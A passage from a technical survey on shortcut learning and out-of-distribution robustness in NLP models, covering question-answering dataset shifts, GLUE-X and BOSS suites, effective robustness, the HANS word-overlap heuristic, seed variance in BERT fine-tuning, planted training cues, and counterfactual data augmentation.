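| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

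The human participants were members of the research team, who first practised on 500 training questions. They did about as well as XLNet on the new Wikipedia questions and 10.4 points better on the Amazon questions, so the Amazon questions were not simply harder for everyone.

Miller and colleagues also tested whether scores fell because the new datasets contained more of the kinds of questions that models find difficult. About 19% of Amazon questions, for example, need world knowledge to connect the wording of the question to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. They averaged a model's SQuAD scores on each kind of question, weighted by how common that kind was in the new dataset. This calculation predicted almost none of the drop when they sorted questions by the reasoning required, and only a small part when they sorted them by answer type or sentence structure. The drop must therefore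 come mostly from lower scores on questions of the same kind, and Miller and colleagues do not identify the cause. Reliance on surface cues is one possible cause, but so are the differences in vocabulary and style between product reviews and encyclopedia articles.

The size of a drop can depend on the scoring rule. On the New York Times questions, XLNet lost nearly 10 points in F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, but about 40 points in exact match, which doesn't. In many cases it probably found the right part of the passage but marked slightly different words. A similar model, XLNet-123, did not have this problem.

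### Suites of tests

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines such tests into a suite. It keeps the training data of eight GLUE tasks and adds 15 OOD test datasets. For example, a model trained on the film reviews in SST-2 must classify reviews from Amazon, Yelp and other sites. The relative drop in performance, (ID − OOD) / ID, averaged 20.05% across the fine-tuned models.

| | Average ID score | Average OOD score | Relative drop |
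|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 80.1 | about 8% |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3% |
| T5-large | 87.7 | 72.8 | 17.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5% |
| BERT-base | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9% |
| T5-small | 80.4 | 65.4 | 18.6% |
| DistilBERT | 80.2 | 61.9 | 22.8% |

The best model scored higher than people on ID data but, on average, 5.5 points lower than people on OOD data. Nearly half of that gap comes from CoLA, where people scored 59.0 on the new grammar test and ELECTRA-large scored 37.9. On reviews, ELECTRA-large scored slightly higher than people (94.7 against 92.4). The average also mixes different kinds of evidence, because one of the two OOD tests for the entailment task RTE is HANS, a controlled test set.

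In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced BOSS, a suite that covers five tasks, including NLI, question answering and toxic comment detection. Each task has one large ID dataset and three OOD datasets, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better than LLMs on ID data, while LLMs with a few worked examples in the prompt did better on OOD data. Neither kind handled the tasks well overall. The comparison needs care because an LLM that never trained on the ID dataset has had no chance to learn its cues, and the OOD datasets are no less familiar to it than the ID one.

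### Why ID and OOD scores rise together

In these studies, models that do better on ID data usually do better on OOD data. In a linear fit to the scores of Miller and colleagues' models, SQuAD scores account for 89% of the variation in Amazon scores (R² = 0.89), and each additional point on SQuAD is associated with 1.36 more points on Amazon. *GLUE-X* reports a roughly linear relation on most of its tasks, and *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports a positive correlation on BOSS.

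A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that every question has a difficulty, that difficulties follow a bell curve, and that a model with ability a answers every question easier than a. If the average difficulty is μ on the ID test and μ′ on the OOD test, and the spread is 1 on both, then

ID = Φ(a − μ) and OOD = Φ(a − μ′),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It follows that

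Φ⁻¹(OOD) = Φ⁻¹(ID) − (μ′ − μ).

After this transformation, called a probit scale, every model loses the same amount, however good it is. Miller and colleagues found that a straight line fits better on this scale, where R² for Amazon rises to 0.94. A constant shift of 0.58 reproduces the Amazon scores in the table above to within half a point for every model except XLNet.

XLNet-123's smaller drop on Amazon does not show that it is much more robust than BiDAF. XLNet-123 lost 9.2 points and BiDAF lost 21.0, but both lost about the same amount on the probit scale. XLNet-123 lost fewer points because it started with a higher SQuAD score, and the same probit drop amounts to fewer points when scores are near 100%.

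Effective robustness is a measure that takes this into account. It is the difference between a model's OOD score and the OOD score that we would expect from its ID score:

effective robustness(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f)),

where β is the trend among models that learned only from the ID dataset. With the shift of 0.58, a SQuAD score of 95.1 predicts about 86 on Amazon. XLNet scored 81.7, so its effective robustness is about −4. People scored 92.1, so theirs is about +6. For BiDAF and XLNet-123, it is close to zero.

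The measure also distinguishes models with similar ID scores. T5-small and DistilBERT scored almost the same on GLUE, but T5-small scored 3.5 points higher on the OOD tests. More training data can also help. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of them, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the trend, but many of the others were close to the trend.

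ID scores do not always predict OOD scores. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC, models in *GLUE-X* with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores. T5-small, for example, scored 71.6 on the OOD tests, while RoBERTa-large scored only 65.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small test set made this possible. The exception is clearer on controlled test sets such as HANS, where *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) finds large differences between models with similar MNLI scores. A single scale of ability cannot describe these results, because two models can be equally good at ordinary sentence pairs but differ in whether they rely on word overlap.

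### Whether OOD scores reveal shortcuts

Many researchers assume that a model with good OOD scores relies less on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the most popular on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with over 2.4 million downloads a month between them.

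They ranked the models twice. One ranking used accuracy on an OOD dataset, and they repeated it for five such datasets. The other used reliance on five shortcuts that earlier work had identified:

- choosing an answer close to words from the question;
- choosing the first name, place or other entity of the type the question asks for;
- looking for rare words that the question and the answer have in common;
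- expecting the answer to contain any words from the question;
- expecting an answer of a certain length.

To measure reliance, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and computed the relative drop,

(accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails) / accuracy where it works.

If a model gets 90% of the first kind right and 81% of the second, its reliance is 10%. The rankings were then averaged over the five shortcuts.

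Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings put about 41 pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.09 means that they do so for about 25 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. In the table, a high τ means that the models that scored best on a dataset also relied least on shortcuts. The last column gives the average reliance on shortcuts of a RoBERTa-Large model trained on that dataset instead.

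| Dataset | τ when used as a test | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions and SearchQA barely predicted reliance on shortcuts, and ordinary SQuAD accuracy predicted it much better. (In another table, Štefánik and colleagues give 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, whose questions were written to fool models.) The three best datasets were only slightly better than SQuAD. The difference between 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs of models, which could easily be due to chance with ten models.

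Even a high τ doesn't guarantee a good choice of model. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average reliance was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large.

Štefánik and colleagues' partial explanation is that the datasets share the same shortcuts. If answers in the OOD dataset also tend to be close to words from the question, a model that relies on that closeness will do well there too. The last column of the table supports this explanation. RoBERTa-Large learned some reliance on the shortcuts from every dataset, and about five times as much from TriviaQA and SearchQA as from SQuAD. Some of that difference may arise because the researchers measured reliance using SQuAD questions, which were unfamiliar to the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA.

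Shared shortcuts cannot fully explain these results, because TriviaQA was the best test set and nearly the worst training set. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so testing on either dataset may mostly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

The measure of reliance is also questionable. Questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for other reasons, as with Gururangan and colleagues' Hard examples. This concern is strongest for answer length, which produced the largest drops, between 10% and 17%, because long answers are harder to match exactly and the researchers counted only exact matches. The ranking for answer length had a τ of at most 0.29 with any dataset's ranking. The high averages come mainly from closeness to the question's words, where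 τ was 0.78 for TriviaQA and 0.81 for SQuAD itself. Stronger models also do better on hard questions of every kind, which would make SQuAD accuracy agree with low reliance even if no model used a shortcut.

The study covers only shortcuts that researchers already knew about. Štefánik and colleagues started with seven and kept the five that had a significant effect on most of the models. A dataset that is poor at revealing these five might reveal others.

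*GLUE-X* provides another kind of evidence that a model can score well OOD for the wrong reasons. Annotators marked the words in reviews that justified the label, and the researchers compared these with the words that most influenced each model's predictions. RoBERTa-large had the third-best OOD average but the lowest overlap with the annotators' choices, with an F1 of 11.5 against 20.5 for the much smaller ELECTRA-small. However, the overlap was low for every model, and RoBERTa-large did fairly well on the same comparison for NLI.

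### What an average can hide

A shortcut that harms only a small part of the data barely affects the average. For this reason, researchers who use CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, also report worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of accuracy(g).

Here each group g consists of the comments that mention one of eight identities and have one of two labels, toxic or non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. If a group makes up 1% of the comments and accuracy on it falls from 93% to 59%, overall accuracy falls by only about a third of a percentage point.

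In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on CivilComments three times with standard training. It averaged 92.6% accuracy but only 59.0% in its worst group. Debiasing raised worst-group accuracy to about 72%. The test comments came from the same source as the training data, so this failure occurs even on in-distribution data and can be seen by breaking down accuracy by group. Reporting the lowest of 16 scores tends to exaggerate the problem slightly, since a small group can score worst by chance.

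RoBERTa did worse, with 55.7% in its worst group, although its HANS accuracy in the same study was about 22 points higher than BERT's. A model can therefore rely much less on one shortcut without relying less on another. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's stronger pretraining helps against word overlap but does not break the association between identity words and toxicity. This may be because pretraining teaches a model about sentence structure, while the link between an identity and a toxic label comes from the comments it trains on.

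### Errors in building the model

Calling the new data "out-of-distribution" does not explain a drop in a model's score. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024) point out that almost any text can count as out-of-distribution because the term has no standard definition. They argue that researchers should first establish internal validity, a term from clinical research that here means the test score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, before asking how far the result carries over to other data.

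Data leakage, one threat to internal validity, occurs when test examples or close copies of them get into the training data. It makes the ID score too high, so a model that was never very good appears to get worse on new data. Miller and colleagues found that three SQuAD submissions with suspiciously high scores on the development set had been trained on it.

A model can also fail on data from another source because it has learned a shortcut. Elangovan and colleagues studied BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on the task of deciding whether an abstract reports that one protein attaches a phosphate group to another (phosphorylation). They built a small decision tree that used only common words and surface patterns, such as how often the protein names occurred and how far apart they were. These features predicted BioBERT's answers better than they predicted the correct labels.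 The tree's agreement with the correct test labels was 0.55 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the tree was fitted to BioBERT's answers instead, its agreement with them was 0.73, and 0.85 on new abstracts.

On the test set, 62.5% of the phosphorylation relations that BioBERT reported were correct. When experts checked 30 of its confident predictions on other abstracts, only six were correct. The new abstracts came from PubMed, as the training data had, so a change of source does not obviously explain the drop. But 30 is a small sample, and a smaller share of predictions will be correct when true cases are rarer, even if the model recognises them just as well. The approach was less informative on other datasets. The best trees' agreement with BioBERT's test predictions reached a κ of only 0.51 on a dataset of chemicals and proteins, and agreement with BERT's reached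 only 0.34 on SNLI, where a few simple patterns could not reproduce what the model had learned.

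## Why training produces these rules

A few surface patterns can reproduce many of BioBERT's answers, but this does not explain why the model learned such patterns. The best-studied case is the word-overlap rule in NLI, which models learn partly because the training data rarely contradict it.

### What the overlap rule costs on MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The overlap rule predicts entailment for all of these pairs, which is correct for 2,158 and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. Their counts for the three HANS heuristics are nested, so subtracting one from another gives the number of pairs of each separate kind.

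| Hypothesis | Pairs that fit the rule | Exceptions | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, but not an unbroken run | 884 | 189 | 82% |
| An unbroken run, but not a constituent | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| A constituent of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |
| All | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |

About half the exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second surface rule, answering "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000 training examples. One of these is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" paired with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

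All 261 exceptions make up only 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 5% on each of them. Its loss on one such pair is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so together they add

261 × 3.0 / 392,702 ≈ 0.002

to the average loss. For comparison, a model that gives every label a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Standard training therefore gains almost nothing by getting the exceptions right.

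In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) count 727 exceptions in MNLI, perhaps because they matched words differently. Even 727 pairs are only 0.19% of the training data.

But the pairs that support the rule are rare too, at 0.5% of the training set, so a model would gain little by learning a rule for full overlap alone. It more likely learns that entailed hypotheses tend to share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do, and applies this broader pattern to full-overlap pairs. This would fit the reverse bias that Rajaee and colleagues found in pairs with few shared words.

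### A shortcut as a shorter rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut by its length. Let |f| be the number of bits needed to describe a rule f in some fixed language, f* the intended rule and X the set of training inputs. A rule r is a shortcut if

r(x) = f*(x) for every x in X, and |r| < |f*|.

In one example, the intended rule accepts any string of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training inputs are all binary strings of up to four digits, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A shortcut rule that accepts just those two strings is right on every training input but wrongly rejects 000111. The shortcut may be shorter than the intended rule. If it is, a learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its data, as the minimum description length (MDL) principle recommends, will choose the shortcut.

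The overlap rule meets this definition only approximately, because it has exceptions in the training data. A natural extension is to add the cost of listing the exceptions. Picking out k exceptions among N pairs takes about

N × h(k/N) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Identifying which 261 of 2,419 pairs are exceptions takes about 1,200 bits, as much as storing 75 parameters at 16 bits each. On this measure, a rule for working out who did what to whom is worth learning only if it adds fewer than 1,200 bits to the description, or if it also helps with other pairs.

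With ten times as much data from the same source, the list of exceptions would take ten times as many bits, while the better rule would stay the same length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the MDL principle to argue that the feature a model prefers depends on the amount of training data. It reports that this account accurately predicted models' behavior on OOD data in experiments with partly synthetic datasets.

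Standard training does not measure description length, however. The argument relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple rules more easily, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on a definition of "simple". One definition counts the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, and another counts the parameters a model needs to learn the rule.

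### The same training with different results

Several rules may fit the training data about equally well, with nothing in the data or the loss that distinguishes between them. Researchers call this underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a general problem for the field.

The clearest case in NLI comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy across the runs.

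| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| HANS, not entailed: overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |
| Subject–object swaps only | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Non-entailed passives only | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

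The best runs had learned something about word order. Every run got at least 93% of the entailed overlap pairs right, so the run that got 55% of the non-entailed ones right had a J of at least 48. This means that run distinguished between the two kinds of pair rather than just answering "entailment" less often.

Nobody could have identified that run from its MNLI accuracy. If exceptions are as rare in the development set as in the training set, the 9,815 development pairs include between 7 and 18 of them, depending on whose count we use. A model that got them all right would score at most 0.2 percentage points higher than one that got them all wrong. The runs also agreed on ordinary examples, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the development set.

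Underspecification does not explain every failure. All 100 runs failed on the passives, and none got more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequences right. On these constructions, training on MNLI led to the wrong rule whatever the seed. All 100 runs also got some ordinary development pairs wrong. In the premise of one such pair, Ca'daan leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, but in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly.

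McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many local minima, sets of parameter values from which no small change reduces it, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes supporting evidence from Juneja and colleagues (2022), who grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their parameters. These groups were essentially the same as those based on success or failure on the HANS overlap pairs.

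### How easily a model can extract a feature

A feature's usefulness to a model depends partly on how often it gives the right answer. *Sometimes less is more* calls this its predictivity,

α = P(y = sign(f(x))),

the share of training examples on which the sign of feature f matches the label y, which is +1 or −1. The paper distinguishes this from availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use the feature.

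A model may rely on a more available feature instead of a more predictive one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found this in experiments on images. Some of their models relied on a feature linearly related to the label, even though a feature with a more complicated relation predicted the label better. When two features were equally predictive, the models usually relied more on the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

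For pretrained language models, Lovering and colleagues (2021) measure availability, or extractability, with a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a feature, such as the presence of a negation, from the model's internal representation of a text. They count the bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who has only the representations. The sender transmits the answers in batches, and after each batch both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. If the feature is easy to extract, the probe soon assigns high probability to most of the correct answers, and the remaining batches require few bits.

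*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applies this kind of measure to negation words and word overlap in SNLI and MNLI. It expresses the result as a compression ratio,

C = n log₂ K / L,

where n is the number of examples, K the number of possible answers and L the number of bits sent. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no answers without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe reduces this to 100, C is 10.

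Comparing the description lengths of two features shows which one a model can extract more easily. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) makes this comparison for GPT-2. Across six sentiment tasks, the ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the target feature's ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. A ratio below 1 means that the spurious feature is easier to extract, so reinforcement learning fine-tuning should favour it.

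Extractability may explain why BERT can fail on subject–object swaps even though it has information about subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that the same pretrained BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. Checking whether two sentences contain the same words may be easier than checking whether the words play the same roles. This is a conjecture, because verb-agreement scores do not measure how easily a classifier can compare roles across two sentences.

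### Learning from a few exceptions

Although the exceptions barely affect the average loss, Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models learn from them. They removed increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap, and trained models on the remaining data. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more pairs, while removing the same number of random pairs had little effect. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining.

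But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so most of the removed pairs must have had at least one hypothesis word that was not in the premise. The experiment shows that exceptions with high overlap matter, but not that a few hundred with full overlap are enough.

A second, more precise experiment used paraphrase detection. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP and several NLI datasets, including MNLI and HANS, and tested it on the Quora part of PAWS, where two questions can share words but differ in meaning. They then removed from QQP the 228 non-paraphrases whose two questions use exactly the same words, about 0.06% of the dataset.

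| Training data | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| QQP alone | 36.1% |
| QQP and NLI data | 45.9% |
| The same, without 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3% |
| The same, without the 228 exceptions | 38.2% |

The extra datasets raised BERT's accuracy by 9.8 points to 45.9%, which still left it wrong on most of the pairs. Removing the 228 exceptions took away 7.7 of those points. But the exceptions were also in QQP when BERT trained on QQP alone, and it scored only 36.1%. They helped mainly in combination with the NLI data, which presumably made it easier for BERT to learn from them.

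Models also take longer to learn exceptions. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This is probably because once a model fits the ordinary examples, their loss is close to zero, and the exceptions make up more of the remaining loss. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT for 20 passes and kept the version with the best MNLI score, it averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original study. Researchers who stop training as soon as ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop while the model is still learning the exceptions.

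The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how hard they are. Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from HANS and on the same number from PAWS. The models soon reached 100% on HANS, whose pairs come from a few templates, but only about 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

The kind of exception may matter as well. Across the 100 BERT runs, mean accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs was highest for overlap (28%), lower for constituents (13%) and lowest for subsequences (5%). The exception counts in MNLI follow the same order, at 189, 58 and 14. This could explain why BERT does worse on subsequences than on constituents, which puzzled McCoy and colleagues. However, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The 189 overlap exceptions also probably include most of the 133 with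 a negation, which would leave only about 56 that require attention to sentence structure.

### Planting a cue

Researchers have less control over a natural cue than over one they add themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues planted cues in the data they used to train Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and LLMs. They trained the models from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). One model took the whole written-out calculation as input, while another with the same architecture took only the text of the step it was working on.

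In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in the training data but not in the OOD test data. Only the model that read everything had access to this value. The researchers measured how often that model gave this value as its answer, which they call the shortcut rate.

Across six cues of this kind, the model given the full input got at least 99.7% of in-distribution examples right but at most 14.7% of out-of-distribution examples. Its shortcut rate was between 69.7% and 99.3%. With the cue hidden, the other model got 86.0% to 99.7% of the same out-of-distribution examples right. This is strong evidence that the cue caused the failures, because most of the wrong answers were the ones the cue predicted, and hiding the cue prevented most of them.

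In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in the fine-tuning data of OLMo-2, an earlier version of the OLMo 3 models used in the word-removal experiments. They built 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, sentences linking a place to its country followed the pattern of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", while sentences about the genre of a work followed a different one. They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the subject area.

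They tested each model with the pattern that belonged to the fact and with a pattern from another subject area. They also replaced important words with synonyms or antonyms, filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech, or paraphrased the sentence with a new pattern. For the instruction-tuned models, the table gives accuracy with the matching pattern, then with the other area's pattern.

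| Model | Original wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 93 / 42 | 91 / 40 | 90 / 41 | 24 / 25 | 53 / 44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92 / 51 | 91 / 43 | 90 / 49 | 22 / 27 | 75 / 63 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94 / 40 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 56 | 13 / 24 | 84 / 50 |

With the original wording, switching to another subject area's sentence pattern lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points. Substituting antonyms lowered scores by almost nothing when the pattern matched the subject area, even though it changed the sentence's meaning. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate sentence patterns with subject areas, and that larger models were no less vulnerable.

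The models relied on the wording as well as the pattern. With random words in the matching pattern, accuracy was only 13% to 24%.

It is also doubtful that using the pattern was a mistake in this task. A person has a birthplace, an occupation and perhaps a religion, and when the wording is this vague, the pattern may be the only sign of which one should complete the sentence. If so, giving a sentence about a person's birthplace the pattern for occupations changes the question. The 13B model's results fit this reading. It did fairly well on paraphrases (84%), whose patterns were new, but not on patterns it had learned to associate with other kinds of fact (40%).

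Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in FlanV2, a set of instruction data from OLMo-2's actual training. In sentiment classification, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms fell from 85% for familiar templates to 48% for unfamiliar ones. But they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had answered that example correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail on a slightly reworded version too, so some drop would appear even if it had learned no link between patterns and tasks.

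*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training an LLM after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

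The researchers planted nine patterns in training data covering arithmetic word problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a sentence limit. Some patterns added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the good answers. Others narrowed the data, for instance by making every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lie between 1 and 5. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The researchers trained 162 models in total, using three sizes of Llama 3.

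Raising the share of affected examples from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply on document questions when the right response to every affected example was "no answer", but on arithmetic it stayed about the same or rose slightly in many cases. The best training method also depended on the task. On document questions with an irrelevant word or date, supervised fine-tuning often scored about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods, DPO and KTO. Both preference methods did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic.

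These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the shortcut rates are, because Shuieh and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether they contained the planted feature. A model could learn to put a date in every answer and still get the answers right. The methods also use different information. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses only the good answers, so it can teach a model to include a date but not that dates distinguish good answers from bad ones.

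Experiments with planted cues can show that a correlation in the training data is enough to produce a shortcut, but not how strong a natural correlation has to be. A planted cue usually works every time it appears, while MNLI's overlap rule fails on 11% of full-overlap pairs. A natural cue also competes with many other cues and may be part of the task, as negation is in NLI. Tu and colleagues' removal experiments avoid these limits because they change a natural cue in the original data.

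### Data, architecture and pretraining

A model's architecture can make a shortcut unavoidable, as in DA, which ignores word order. But some of the 100 BERT runs got over half the swaps right and others got none. BERT's architecture and MNLI together therefore don't force it to rely on overlap for these pairs.

SPINN, which uses a parse tree, did better than DA and ESIM on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture matters. They infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's design helps it use that evidence. But SPINN also did worse on the entailed pairs. Its J was only about 2 for subsequences and 4 for constituents, so most of the apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often.

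Yang, Li and colleagues give better evidence that a model's design matters. They prevented the shortcut by hiding irrelevant text, without changing the underlying calculations. The same approach would be hard to apply to NLI, where any word in either sentence might affect the answer.

McCoy and colleagues think BERT's main problem is its training data. BERT nearly solved HANS when they added similar pairs to that data, so it was able to use sentence structure, but the original data rarely required it. The removal experiments also support this view.

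Pretraining affects how much a model can learn from the same data. Tu and colleagues compared pretrained models with a BERT model initialized with random parameters.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
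| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points with the same architecture and MNLI data. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored another 11.6 points higher. But on PAWS, none of the pretrained models scored more than two points above BERT without pretraining. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from exceptions in its fine-tuning data but does not help it handle patterns missing from that data. On this view, QQP contained too few exceptions for sentences as complex as those in PAWS.

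## Changing the data or the training objective

If a model fails because its training data reward a shortcut, removing that reward should fix the failure, so each attempted fix also tests that explanation. The results are most informative when the test examples differ from anything the researchers added to the training data and accuracy on ordinary data stays about the same.

### Adding the missing examples

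The overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the MNLI training pairs to which it applies. McCoy and colleagues lowered this share by adding 30,000 new pairs, which were built from the 30 HANS templates but do not appear in HANS itself. About 15,000 of the new pairs are exceptions to the rule, compared with 261 in MNLI, so the rule is right for only about 53% of the pairs to which it applies in the combined training set.

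After retraining, BERT, ESIM and SPINN did very well on HANS, so their original failure came largely from the data. DA still failed on examples where word order matters. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but SPINN's fell from 67.0% to 63.9% and DA's from 72.4% to 66.0%.

To check whether the models had simply memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some out of the added data and tested the models on those. BERT did well on sentences that begin with an adverb, where it has to distinguish words like "certainly" from words like "probably". But it got 0% right on entailed passives, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". BERT trained on MNLI alone had labelled nearly all of these correctly.

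The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned a new surface cue, answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. The test was deliberately hard because every added passive had the opposite label, and including both entailed and non-entailed passives avoids the problem. But researchers who add examples to remove one cue need to check whether those examples introduce others.

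McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the older set of cat-and-dog comparisons. Accuracy improved greatly on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. Memorised templates cannot explain this gain, because the comparisons differ from HANS in construction and vocabulary.

### Editing examples until the label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. The edited examples resemble contrast sets but are used for training. For example, "A man naps on a bench" entails "The man is asleep". If a worker changes the premise to "A man jogs past a bench", the same hypothesis becomes a contradiction, so the word "asleep" no longer predicts the label.

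Models trained on the original examples did badly on the edited ones, and models trained on the edited examples did badly on the originals. Models trained on both sets did well on both. This shows that training on the original data had made the models depend on something the edits changed. However, the edited test examples were produced by the same procedure as the edited training examples.

The benefits have been mixed on data from other sources. Joshi and He (2022) offer two reasons in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. An edit changes only some of the features that properly determine a label, and a model may not learn to use the ones that workers leave unchanged. The edits can also strengthen existing cues. For instance, if workers usually turned an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", a model would learn little about conflicting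 dates or places, and "not" would predict contradiction even better than before.

### Balancing words and labels

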